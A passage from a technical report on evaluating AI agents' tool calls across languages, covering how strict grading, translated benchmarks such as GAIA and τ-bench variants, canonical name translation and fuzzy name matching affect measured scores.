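GRPO improved the language score less for named entities, such as cities (from 61.7% to 79.8%), than for commands (from 44.3% to 83.6%) or free text (from 48.5% to 81.2%). One possible reason is that the test's rules for names conflict. The prompt for translating the dataset included instructions to keep city names in English, but also to transliterate named entities even when they are arguments. In one of the paper's examples, a Spanish speaker asks for a flight to París. Chauhan and colleagues present "París" as the correct destination and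 "Paris" as an error, contrary to the first instruction.

### Whether a mismatch is a real failure

Luo and colleagues concede that strict matching penalises harmless variation, but defend it because it shows whether a call can run without further help. If an airline's system accepts only English city names, a call with a Hindi name will not make the booking, even if the agent understood the request. Such a call can also fail silently or trigger the wrong action, so the user may not find out. Marking it as correct would be a false positive.

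However, the grader never ran these calls. The claim that they would fail rests on an assumption about the tools, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They describe English-only values as a common convention but do not argue that tools should work that way. Their own paraphrases give some reason to doubt the assumption. If an English synonym is enough to fail a call, the grader probably accepts fewer strings than many real tools do, such as a shop's search box that finds the same products for "sofa" and "couch".

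The right language for a value in a tool call depends on which argument it fills. When a tool offers a fixed set of options, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit", a Hindi word for one of them is an error, and the tool's description normally lists what it accepts. Agents seldom make this error. Even before training, the Amazon team's model used the right language for 92.3% of such values. For the text of a message, English is usually wrong when the user wrote in Hindi. The right form of a name used in a search depends on what the database contains and how it searches.

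Both tests gave agents non-English requests and English tool descriptions, but one expected values in English and the other expected them in the user's language. An agent cannot satisfy both unless the task specifies which language to use. If it doesn't, a mismatch is better evidence of an incomplete test than of a poor agent. Some agents, however, passed Hindi values even when the instructions explicitly asked for English ones, and those mismatches are the agent's fault.

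Separate scores show where a call failed, which helps in choosing a repair. A tool that accepted either language could recover at most 39 points for the untrained Amazon model. The gain would probably be smaller, because some values in the wrong language may also have had the wrong meaning, and the language score does not separate these out. Luo and colleagues do separate them, and a more flexible tool would help only with their same-meaning class.

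Other ways of dividing the score can hide the language mismatch. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compares each combination of tool, argument name and value separately, so a call with one bad value earns partial credit. Its language score covers only the model's reasoning. An agent that reasons in Hindi and passes a Hindi city name therefore gets full marks for language, and the mismatch is recorded only as a wrong value.

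A grader can also be lenient about argument values while remaining strict about everything else. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives a model judge rules based on BFCL's. Function and argument names must match exactly, but the judge can accept a number written as a string. A tester could add a similar rule for city names in another language. The judge would then accept a translated "New York", but it still could not determine whether the weather service would have accepted that name.

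Someone has to run the call to find that out. The tasks used by Luo and colleagues end after one call, so an agent never sees an error message and cannot try again in English, as it might in a longer task. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by stating the expected language in an argument's description, for example "city name in English". In *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, the average success rate fell from 68% to 55% when the descriptions of some tools were translated into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese.

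## GAIA in five languages: keeping exact matching and correcting the answers

GAIA is a set of 466 research questions for AI agents, each with one short correct answer. (Gaia2, which uses simulated apps, is a different test.) An agent can search the web, open files or run code, but the grader checks only its final answer, so searching in the wrong language does no harm if the agent still finds the right information. That answer is a string, though, and when researchers translated GAIA, some reference answers no longer fit their questions. LILT, a company that sells translation and AI evaluation, kept exact matching and corrected the questions and answers.

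*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) aims for questions that people find simple but tedious. One asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). Another shows a tub of ice cream and asks by what percentage its butterfat differs from the federal standard (+4.6). A harder one asks which astronaut in a particular NASA group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was (White; 5876). In 2023, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. By June 2026, the top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* had reached 93.36% on the 300 questions whose answers are secret.

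### What the clean-up covers

Mialon and colleagues call their comparison a "quasi exact match", which is a normalised match. The code that Hugging Face publishes for it chooses one of three procedures, depending on the reference answer:

1. If the reference is a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and converts the rest to a number. The two numbers must be equal, with no allowance for rounding.
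2. If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the code splits both answers at those marks. The two lists must have the same number of items in the same order. Text items keep their punctuation, but spaces and capitals don't count.
3. Any other reference is plain text. The code removes spaces and punctuation from both strings, lowercases them and checks that they are identical.

These rules can fail even in English. The astronaut question requires commas as thousands separators. If the agent correctly answers "White; 5,876", the code splits the number at the comma, finds three items instead of two and rejects the answer.

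German writes decimals with a comma, so a German answer to the ice cream question would be "+4,6". If the reference is +4.6, the code deletes the comma, reads 46 and rejects the answer. If the reference is changed to "+4,6", the code accepts the correct answer, but it also accepts the wrong answer "+4,06". Python does not recognise "+4,6" as a number, so the code treats it as a list of 4 and 6, and it reads the "06" in "+4,06" as 6.

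Hindi and Arabic digits cause less trouble. Python's number conversion accepts decimal digits from any script, according to *Make float documentation more accurate*, a correction to the Python manual. The answer ९० therefore matches 90, although Unicode normalisation would not make them identical. But the conversion accepts only a full stop as the decimal mark. Löwis (2010), in *Python and the Unicode Character Database*, argued that the conversion was meant for programmers' data, not for what users type, since "1,000" means a thousand in the United States and one in Germany.

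The punctuation rule covers 32 characters, all of which are on an American keyboard. PyMOTW's *string*, a guide to Python's string module, lists them. They don't include the Hindi full stop, the Arabic comma or German opening quotation marks.

| Reference | Agent's answer | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | ९० | Reads the Hindi digits as 90 | Correct answer accepted |
| 5876 | 5.876 (German thousands separator) | Reads a number just below 6 | False negative |
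| भारत (India) | भारत। | Keeps the Hindi full stop | False negative |
| Two Arabic city names with an English comma | The same names with an Arabic comma | Finds one item instead of two | False negative |
| +4,6 | +4,06 | Compares 4 with 4 and 6 with 6 | False positive |

The code also omits Unicode normalisation, so the two ways of storing "José" do not match. Testers who reuse the code inherit all these gaps. EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, copies the scoring rules unchanged.

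### How MAPS translated the questions and answers

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated four tests, including the 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set, into 11 languages. Google Translate produced a first version, and a language model checked whether it kept the meaning. If it did, the model polished the wording; otherwise, it translated the English from scratch. A further check looked for faults that polishing can introduce, such as answering the question instead of translating it, and restored the Google version if it found any.

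The paper's main text describes the reference answers as identical in every language, but an appendix mentions translating the expected outputs as well as the questions. The errors that LILT later found suggest that some answers were translated and others were left in English.

Native speakers reviewed about a quarter of the translations and judged 94% of them answerable. But their review sheet had columns for the English text and its translation, not for the reference answer. A reviewer could correctly mark a question as answerable without seeing that its reference answer was wrong.

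The agent that Hofman and colleagues ran on GAIA scored 47.4% in English and averaged 35.8% in the other languages. When they translated the questions back into English before the agent saw them, the average rose to 42.0%. They concluded that translation quality could not explain the whole gap. However, they then translated the agent's results back into the original language and graded them against the same uncorrected reference answers, so a faulty reference would still have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. Some of the remaining 5.4-point gap may therefore come from errors in the reference answers.

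### Answers translated too little or too much

*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) describes two opposite errors in such translations. One is translating too little. For example, a chess question was translated into German, but its reference answer remained Rd5 (rook to d5). A German player would write Td5, because the German word for rook is *Turm*. The grader doesn't remove letters before comparing answers, so it rejects the correct German move.

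The opposite error affected a question whose answer is CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba. The translation system mistook the code for the English word "cub" and translated it into Arabic as "lion cub". The question still asked for a three-letter country code, so an agent that followed it would answer "CUB" and be marked wrong.

The two errors distort scores differently. No agent that understands the Cuba question can pass it, so the error lowers every competent agent's Arabic score by the same amount. On the chess question, an agent gets credit for ignoring the user's language and answering in English notation, so the error can change which of two agents ranks higher even if both found the right move.

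The translator has to know where an answer comes from and what form the question requests before deciding whether to translate it. A string that the agent must copy from an English document has to stay in English. Kim and colleagues also warn against transliterating obscure names that have no settled local spelling, because this adds ambiguity.

### The audit in three stages

Kim and colleagues started from the MAPS translations and reviewed all 165 tasks in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

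First, simple programs checked that each question was in the right language, that it did not contain its own answer, and that fixed terms such as numbers and web addresses had been kept. LILT's *Beyond Translation* (2026) includes country codes among these terms. This check could catch the missing CUB, but not the error in Rd5, which was left unchanged when it should have been translated.

Next, language-model judges checked the meaning. Each answered one yes-or-no question, about fluency, accuracy, cultural fit, or whether the answer fitted the question. Kim and colleagues avoided a single overall rating because models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

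Finally, bilingual linguists reviewed every task alongside the results of the automatic checks. People are biased too, toward approving text that reads well, so the team trained each linguist individually and required a tick or a blank for every type of problem. A second linguist and a machine learning researcher then reviewed the result.

The linguists edited questions as well as answers. They changed between 81% (in German) and 100% (in Hindi) of the tasks, and between 25% and 55% of the words. Some edits turned the task into a new one. For example, a question about returning bottles for a refund during an American road trip was moved to Korea, with Korean roads, metric units, a Korean recycling scheme and a different date.

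Other edits made tasks harder. The linguists removed the answer, "Honolulu, Quincy", from a machine translation that should have been in German but had come out in Italian. Another task was a riddle written backwards in English. The Korean translator had put most of the sentence in normal order, and the linguists reversed it again.

### Scores before and after

Kim and colleagues tested three leading models of early 2026 in Open Deep Research, an agent in which a manager model delegates web searches to a second agent. The manager had at most 12 steps per task, so if it used several to interpret a garbled question, it had fewer left for answering it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the machine translation and then with the audited version.

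| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 → 47.3 | 34.6 → 52.1 | 32.1 → 49.1 |
| German | 47.3 → 63.6 | 49.7 → 66.7 | 49.7 → 66.7 |
| Hindi | 34.6 → 60.0 | 38.2 → 63.6 | 29.7 → 62.4 |
| Korean | 33.3 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 64.8 | 33.3 → 58.8 |
| Portuguese | 47.3 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 65.5 | 49.1 → 63.0 |
| English | 66.7 | 73.9 | 79.4 |

Every score rose, by between 10.9 points (GPT-5.4 in Portuguese) and 32.7 points (Claude in Hindi). The remaining gap to English ranges from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude in Arabic. The audit reduced the average gap across all 15 comparisons by about three fifths, from 33.7 points to 13.1.

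These gains are too large to be due to chance. All 15 changes are improvements, and the smallest is a net 18 tasks out of 165, or 10.9 percentage points. By comparison, the same agent's score ranged from 44.5% to 50.9% across the three English runs of MAPS, which used the same questions.

### How much of the gain came from the answer key

LILT attributes the average gain of 20.7 points to measurement error in the translated test, not to weakness in the agents. That is reasonable where the old task was broken, as with the Cuba question. It is less clear for the road trip question, because the audited version is about different facts. An agent that fails the American question translated into Korean but passes the Korean replacement may have found the replacement easier. The linguists tried to keep the difficulty constant by searching the local web themselves, but they did not run an agent on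 the tasks during the review.

To see which corrections mattered, Kim and colleagues counted how often Gemini's verdict changed after the audit, in either direction, for tasks with each type of problem. The verdict changed in 67.9% of tasks where the answer had not fitted the question, and in about half of those with problems of cultural fit, accuracy or difficulty. Fluency was the most common complaint, but the verdict changed in only 40.6% of those tasks.

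This ordering fits the idea that a wrong answer key does the most damage, but the figures are correlations, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A single task could have several problems, so a change caused by correcting the answer may also be counted under clumsy wording. The count also includes tasks that went from right to wrong, as would happen if an agent answered Rd5 in German, which passes before the correction and fails after it. Some verdicts would have changed if the agent had tried the same question again, which the comparison does not measure. The rates apply only to the flagged tasks, so a rare problem could have a high rate and still add little to the total gain.

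A tester could estimate the effect of the corrected key more cleanly by using it to regrade the agents' saved answers to the machine-translated questions, leaving out tasks where the audit changed the question's meaning. Any gain would then come from the key alone. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

The scoring code may also have affected the results. LILT's results page, *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, mentions changes to the scoring to handle decimal commas and other local formats. The paper describes only the usual removal of spaces, capitals and punctuation. If the modified code graded both versions, it does not affect the comparison. If it graded only the audited version, some of the gain came from better clean-up rather than better translation.

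The remaining gap is also an imperfect measure of the agents' ability. Images, recordings and PDF files stayed in English. The English questions and answers have been public since 2023, so a model may have memorised some of them, which would help it most in English. In Arabic, where the gap is largest, the linguists edited only 25.4% of the words, less than half the share in Hindi. The agents may be worse at Arabic, or the audit may have missed more faults there. Some of those faults could be in the answer format. Under GAIA's standard prompt, agents must leave out articles, but many Arabic country names include the article as part of the word, such as الأردن (Jordan), and the published code would not match an answer that omitted it.

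### One corrected answer or several

Once the key is corrected from Rd5 to Td5, exact matching rejects an agent that solves the German chess question but writes the move in English notation. If the question doesn't specify the notation, this is still a false negative. Accepting both forms would prevent it, and would be safe in German because no piece has the letter R.

The same list would not be safe in Portuguese, where the rook is *torre* and the king is *rei*, so Td5 moves the rook and Rd5 moves the king. A grader that accepted both could pass an agent that chose the wrong piece. Adding the English original to every key would therefore be a mistake, and someone who knows the notation has to write the list for each language.

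One reference answer is enough when the question allows only one form, such as an Olympic code or a phrase copied from a document. Sometimes the tester can restrict the form by adding an instruction such as "in German notation" to the question. An agent that then gives the English Rd5 has ignored the instruction and should be marked wrong.

Lists are most useful for names, which often have several correct spellings. Later tests avoid some of this variation by using one set translation for each name, but that helps only if the agent can see that translation. A list can be incomplete, as the paraphrased requests in *Lost in Execution* showed, but a tester can add a missing spelling and rescore the old answers.

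Numbers are better checked with code than against a list. A list would need an entry for every combination of digits, separators and units, whereas code that is given the answer's language can parse "4,6" as a decimal and reject "4,06".

OpenJarvis' *gaia exact*, another scorer for GAIA, keeps the normalised match and adds a model judge as a fallback. If the judge receives only the answers that the match rejects, it could accept Rd5 in German without anyone writing a list. It would never be given "+4,06", because the match already accepts it.

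## BabelArena and SEATauBench: one fixed translation for every name

LILT's linguists had one short answer per question to correct, but in a test that grades the state of a database, the same name can occur in many places, and all of them have to match. BabelArena and SEATauBench use canonical translation, which means choosing one translation for each name or term and reusing it throughout the test.

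### A booking with two spellings

*τ-bench* (2024) and its successors test agents on customer service. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to this customer, follows the company's policy and calls tools that read or change the company's database. Each task has a reference sequence of tool calls. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the state that this sequence would produce, which *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls final-state evaluation. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) notes that the match has to be strict. In shop and airline tasks, a second check covers what the agent told the customer.

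A program can grade this way because the authors wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database. A translation can break that condition without anyone noticing. Suppose a customer asks in Hindi to book a flight for a passenger called Anand. The customer's instructions spell the name आनंद, but the reference call, which someone translated separately, uses the other accepted spelling, आनन्द. The agent books the right flight with the right card and copies the name as the customer wrote it. The final database then differs from the reference database in one field, so the run fails. Repeating the task doesn't reveal the problem, because every agent that copies the name fails in the same way.

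### How BabelArena keeps the names together

BabelArena takes 699 tasks from four existing tests, including the latest version of *τ-bench*, and presents each in 23 languages. Kuang and colleagues adapted them with a procedure called BabelFlow, in which language models do most of the work:

1. A coding agent reads the test's code and runs it in English. It lists every piece of text the test uses while running and records which pieces must agree. In the booking example, it would link the name in the customer's instructions to the name in the reference call.
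2. The same agent marks each piece as preserved, freely translated or canonically translated. Preserved text, such as tool names, ID numbers and dates, stays identical to the last byte, and the agent has to give a reason for keeping it. Free translation is for prose such as instructions and policies. Canonical translation is for text that must match elsewhere, such as cities, products, weekdays and words the grader searches for.
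3. A second model translates the extracted text, with placeholders protecting IDs and code. It takes canonical translations from a shared list, and BabelFlow writes the results back into their original positions.
4. Three more agents, each using a different model, run the English and translated versions side by side. They perform the same actions in both and compare the tools' replies, the changes to the database and the grader's decisions. They also check the meaning of the text.
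5. People review every problem that any of the three reported. They discard false alarms and send the rest back to the step that caused them. The cycle repeats until no problems remain, and reviewers then check a random sample of complete tasks.

The side-by-side runs would catch the booking fault, since the same actions would pass in English and fail in Hindi. They are less useful when a translation is consistent but wrong. If a shop sells dates and the list translates the fruit as a calendar day, all the strings still match. *DataSpace* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, has the same limitation. It uses one replacement map to rewrite a database and the query that searches it, and translates the question with the same terms. Running the query confirms that it fits the database, but a model judge has to check that the question still means the same thing.

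BabelArena also leaves some names untranslated. Kuang and colleagues include cities among the canonical translations, but in the prompt they used to check the agents' language, they explain that brand, hotel and city names stay in their original form "so that tool calls still match". This safely avoids mismatches, but the agent never has to handle those names in the user's own script.

### Forty tasks in Chinese

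To test what each part of the procedure contributed, Kuang and colleagues adapted 40 tasks into Chinese in three ways. They counted tasks with broken references, where a name is inconsistent or refers to nothing, and tasks with behavioural mismatches, where equivalent actions have different results in the two languages. They also measured how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each method used relative to the method that used the fewest.

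| Method | Broken references | Behavioural mismatches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text translated independently | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Canonical translation added | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| Full procedure, with checks and human review | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.35 |

Independent translation broke references in eight tasks. Canonical translation alone reduced this to three but used 78% more tokens. The checking agents and human reviewers fixed two more and apparently missed the last one. They added twice as much to the cost as the canonical list did, but this may still be worthwhile because a tester pays for the translation once, while a broken task distorts every later run.

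These rates are rough because finding no behavioural mismatches in only 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Chinese is also one of the languages that models handle best, and the procedure may work less well in Khmer or Lao. Human experts gave samples of the translations in BabelArena's seven high-resource languages, those with the most training text, an average rating of 4.28 out of 5. For the other 16 languages, the ratings of 4.02 and 3.91 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the three checking models. The experiment counted faults in the test but did not measure how much they changed any agent's score.

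### SEATauBench: English underneath

*SEATauBench* adapts 278 tasks from the τ-bench family to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. It keeps the tools in English and puts a software layer between them and the agent. In the fully translated version, an agent working in Vietnamese sees tool descriptions, options and replies in Vietnamese. When the agent calls a tool, the layer looks up each Vietnamese value in a fixed table and passes on the English equivalent. The layer also converts the final values into English before grading, so the grader can compare them with the original reference.

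The table has to work in both directions. The Vietnamese word *xanh* can mean green or blue, so if a translator had used it for both, the layer could not have told which one the agent wanted. *SEATauBench* reports 430 checks of fixed values, such as options and status labels, which found no collisions or double translations.

Product names were less consistent. Orders in the shop's database repeat the names of the products they contain, and 2,849 of 14,890 ordered items had a different name from the one in the catalogue. The share ranged from 5% in Filipino to 28% in Vietnamese. In Indonesian, an order might contain a *lampu belajar* (study lamp) that the catalogue lists as a *lampu meja* (table lamp). The tools for changing orders identify items by number, so an agent can still complete the task, but it might conclude that the two names refer to different lamps. The team corrected the names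 in a later release but ran its experiments on the uncorrected version.

The experiments varied how much of each task was in the other language:

| What the agent sees in the other language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Conversation | 61% |
| Tool descriptions | 55% |
| Conversation, tools, policies and database | 51% |

The average for tool descriptions covers two models and the other averages cover three, so the differences between rows are not exactly comparable. The success rate on fully translated tasks was lowest in Thai, at 45%, and highest in Mandarin, at 58%.

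Error counts give some idea of how much string matching mattered. A model judge reviewed the runs of one agent, GPT-5 mini, and found 13 wrong argument values in 342 English runs of the shop tasks. It found 8 to 25 per language when only the conversation or only the tools were translated, but 67 to 87 when the database was translated too. The airline tasks showed no comparable jump. Mismatched product names could explain this pattern, although the judge's category also includes calls in which the agent chose the wrong item. The agent skipped a required action or broke the company's policy much more often than it gave a wrong value, and the *SEATauBench* team concluded that reasoning over many steps was the larger problem.

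The simulated customer also did worse in translation. The judge found serious errors by the customer in 21% of English runs and 23% to 31% of fully translated ones, so part of the fall in success may not be due to the agent.

### A rerun in Japanese

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *J-tau* that the translated test caused failures. They used the SEATauBench procedure to make a Japanese version of the tasks and compared it with J-tau, their more thorough adaptation. J-tau replaces American names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones (Emma Kim becomes 木村翼, Kimura Tsubasa), and its tools accept Japanese values. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to attribute each failure to the agent, the simulated customer or the test. The table shows the 342 runs of the shop tasks for each combination.

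| Agent | Version | Passed | Agent at fault | Customer at fault | Test at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | SEATauBench procedure | 256 | 18 | 14 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | J-tau | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | SEATauBench procedure | 236 | 36 | 14 | 56 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | J-tau | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 |

With the SEATauBench procedure, faults in the test caused more than half of each agent's failures. Yano and colleagues attribute this mainly to tools that had Japanese descriptions but accepted only English values. In one run, a customer cancelled an order and gave the reason 不要になった ("no longer needed"), wording that came from the tool's description. The agent submitted this reason twice, the tool rejected it both times, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. SEATauBench's layer should have converted the reason into English, but evidently did not. The same fault may or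 may not have affected the five original languages. The comparison also favours J-tau somewhat, because its makers repaired 12 shop tasks that were already faulty in English.

Another run shows an advantage of grading the final database. The customer gave the name ダイキ・ジョンソン in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words, but the database contained only "Daiki Johnson", so the lookup found nobody. The agent checked the spelling with the customer, searched again and completed the task. The run passed because a failed lookup leaves the database unchanged. A grader that checked each call, like the one in *Lost in Execution*, would have rejected the first attempt.

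The simulated customer wrote the name in katakana, even though its instructions allowed it to leave proper nouns in English. A fixed translation therefore has to be used in the customer's lines as well as in the test's files, and a model can depart from it in any conversation.

Thorough adaptation also caused problems. In the English test, the simulated customer could work out a missing name from an email address or user ID. The Latin spelling of a Japanese name doesn't determine its characters, so Yano and colleagues had to add the name to the instructions for 22 shop tasks. Translating the simulated customer's general guidelines into Japanese also made the customer more likely to end a conversation too early. When the team restored the English guidelines, failures caused by the customer fell from 36 to 12 for GLM-5.2.

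### When the agent chooses another word

Canonical translation removes faults that the test's makers introduced and lets them keep exact matching, which is repeatable and takes little compute. It doesn't stop an agent from choosing to translate a name, as agents did in the joint test when they turned Telugu names back into English despite consistent transliteration. An agent also can't use the listed translation if it has never seen it.

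BabelArena's shopping tasks show how much work this can cause. The agent has to find products with a tool that ranks them by the words they share with the search phrase. In the eight low-resource languages, 54% to 69% of each model's searches found nothing, compared with 6% to 17% in English. In one Telugu task, Qwen 3.8 Max began by searching in English, and the right products appeared only when it used Telugu, around its 160th tool call. It made 201 calls, compared with 25 for the same task in English. Claude Opus 4.8 found a parka immediately in English by searching for "Himalayan", but in Belarusian it took 102 calls to find a phrase that worked. Both agents bought the right products, so the success rate does not reflect the extra effort.

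The agent deserves much of the blame in the Telugu task, because it could have tried the customer's language earlier. The Belarusian case is less clear, because the agent had to guess how the translator had worded a product name, and a real shop's search might have matched the name despite a different word ending.

These mismatches seldom appear as the main reason for failure in BabelArena. Kuang and colleagues used a model to classify 1,600 failed runs of service tasks, such as ordering food, in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. The classifier identified a language problem as the main cause in 3% to 5% of each tested model's failures, mostly misuse of tools, and most often in Tamil. That share is probably too low for languages with little training data, because half of the runs were in English or Chinese. Each run could also have only one main cause, so an agent that searched repeatedly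 in the wrong language might count as stuck in a loop.

Some failures with names should still count as failures. In J-tau, a small model took a customer's name, 佐々木春香 (Sasaki Haruka), and put the family name in the given-name field. The lookup failed even though every character was right. A Japanese user would run into the same error outside a test.

Canonical translation also makes test data tidier than the data agents would meet in use. An Indian company's customer list might contain some names in Devanagari and others in Latin letters, and the same person might appear twice under different spellings. An agent that does well when every name has one spelling may still fail to find that customer. On the telephone, an agent hears a name and has no spelling to copy. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in five languages with translations that native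 speakers had reviewed. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but it was 14.7 points lower than in English in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin, where the agents had trouble with tools, names and the timing of their replies.

A tester can deliberately restore some of this variation. For example, the database could contain आनन्द while the customer writes आनंद, and the canonical list could link both spellings to the same passenger. The grader would convert either spelling to the canonical one before checking for an exact match, but the agent would still have to find the passenger.

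## Fuzzy matching of names across scripts

A list of canonical translations keeps a test's own files consistent, but an agent can still spell a name differently. A fuzzy match accepts any spelling close enough to the expected one. Banks have long used fuzzy matching to check customers against sanctions lists. WebShop, a shopping test for agents, scores a purchase partly by how many words the purchased product's title shares with the title of the right product. The main difficulty with names is that the names of two different people can be more alike than two spellings of the same name.

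### How to score two spellings

The edit distance d between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − d / max(length)

"Mohammed" and "Muhammad" differ by two substitutions in eight letters, so their similarity is 0.75. "Rahul Sharma" and "Rahil Sharma" may well be two people, but their names differ by one substitution in twelve characters, so the similarity is 0.92.

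The threshold is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. A threshold of 0.9 rejects the variant spelling and accepts the stranger's name, while 0.7 accepts both and 0.95 rejects both. No threshold gets both pairs right, because the stranger's name scores higher than the variant spelling. The formula also gives low scores to short names that differ by one letter, since one letter is a large share of the name. For example, "Ali" and "Aly" score only 0.67.

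Jaro-Winkler similarity counts the characters that two strings share in roughly the same place, and gives extra credit for a shared beginning. For strings of lengths a and b:

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

Here m is the number of matching characters, t is half the number of matching characters that appear in a different order, and p is the number of identical characters at the start of both names, up to four. Two equal characters match only if their positions differ by no more than half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. For "Mohammed" and "Muhammad", m is 6, t is 0 and p is 1, so J is 0.83 and JW is 0.85.

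Both measures depend on word order. Edit distance treats nearly every letter of "Sharma Rahul" as different from "Rahul Sharma". A token sort comparison first puts the words of each name in alphabetical order, which makes the two identical. A token set comparison gives the maximum score if all the words of one name occur in the other, so it matches "Rahul Sharma" with "Rahul Kumar Sharma", who may be a different person.

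A phonetic code represents roughly how a name sounds. Soundex, one of the oldest, keeps the first letter, drops vowels and a few weak consonants, and replaces the other letters with digits that stand for groups of similar sounds. Chaudhary, Choudhary and Chowdhury all become C360, so Soundex matches spelling variants that edit distance handles badly. But it also gives different names the same code, such as R400 for Rahul, Rahil and Riley.

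| Pair, in lower case | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler | Same Soundex codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed / Muhammad | 0.75 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Rahul Sharma / Rahil Sharma | 0.92 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Rahul Sharma / Rahul Sharda | 0.92 | 0.97 | No |
| Rahul Sharma / राहुल शर्मा | 0.08 | 0.39 | Soundex has no codes for Devanagari |

The names in the last row have a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.39 because the space they share counts as a character in the correct order. Any two unrelated two-word names of similar length in these scripts would score about the same.

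Transliterating the Hindi name first raises the edit similarity. The letter-by-letter result, "Rahula Sharma", scores 0.92 against "Rahul Sharma", and so does the stranger's name. The surname चौधरी might come out as "Chaudhari", which scores only 0.56 against "Chowdhury".

### What banks gain and lose

Banks must check every customer against sanctions lists, and failures have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a test of matching such records. A missed match can lead to a penalty, while a false match can delay a payment until an employee reviews it. The search tool at OFAC, the US sanctions office, uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic code.

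*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measures what language models would add. The economists took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They made 2,756 pairs by matching each string with an identical copy, a random other string, a variant with the same meaning and a similar string with a different meaning. GPT-4o helped write the variants in small batches, which the economists reviewed.

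One of the names was Mellat Insurance Company. The edit formula gives a score of 0.54 to "Mellat Ins. Co.", which is the same firm, and 0.79 to "Mellot Insurance Corp.", which is a different one. Across the close pairs, the fuzzy methods gave similar average scores to true and false matches. The language models, which rated each pair from 0 to 100, mostly gave scores near one end of the scale, so their results changed little as the threshold moved from 80 to 95. The fuzzy methods missed many more true matches at the higher thresholds.

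Some of the models' advantage came from handling abbreviations, which a program can expand. On the raw text, the models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. After clean-up steps such as replacing "ltd" with "limited", the advantage fell to about 17%. Against the best fuzzy method, a weighted combination of several comparisons, it was 11%. The models kept much more of their advantage in avoiding false positives. The four larger models produced 92% fewer than that combination, and the four smaller ones 80% fewer.

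Half the pairs in the study were true matches. In a bank, nearly all comparisons are between different parties, so with any of these methods a much larger share of alerts would be false.

Allen and Hatfield measured running cost as time, not money:

| Method | Seconds for 400 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy methods | 0.007 |
| Smaller language models | 135 |
| Larger language models | 180 |
| Cascade ending in a larger model | 99 |
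| Cascade ending in the fastest larger model | 49 |

The cascade first accepts identical strings. It then computes the weighted fuzzy score for the remaining pairs, rejects those below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends the rest to a language model. Accuracy was practically unchanged. However, the economists chose the two limits based on how the fuzzy scores related to the screening outcomes, so new data might need different ones. The saving also depends on how many pairs are easy. In the main dataset, half the pairs were either identical or random, and the exact and fuzzy steps can settle most of those.

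In an agent test, the speed difference matters most inside a tool. At these rates, a larger model would take about 90 seconds to compare one name with 200 contacts, one pair at a time, while a fuzzy method would take less than four milliseconds.

The study has little on personal names in different scripts. It left out individuals because OFAC's lists contain many transliterations of their names. All ten countries it covered write their main languages in the Roman alphabet. Allen and Hatfield expect clean-up rules to be less reliable for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common origins on the lists. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), which tests language models on Turkish name variants, cites earlier work in which errors were concentrated in transliteration between scripts.

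### One threshold for two scripts

Thresholds that suit one script may be wrong for another. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether two names belonged to the same person, and varied only the script. They used 601 pairs from Wikidata, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. The models often had to know who the person was as well as compare the spellings, so the results do not directly measure how well they match a name with its own transliteration.

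With instructions in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It rejected almost all the pairs of different people in either script. Gemma, another small model, was biased toward accepting pairs. It accepted 91.8% of the matching pairs in Devanagari but also about three quarters of the pairs of different people.

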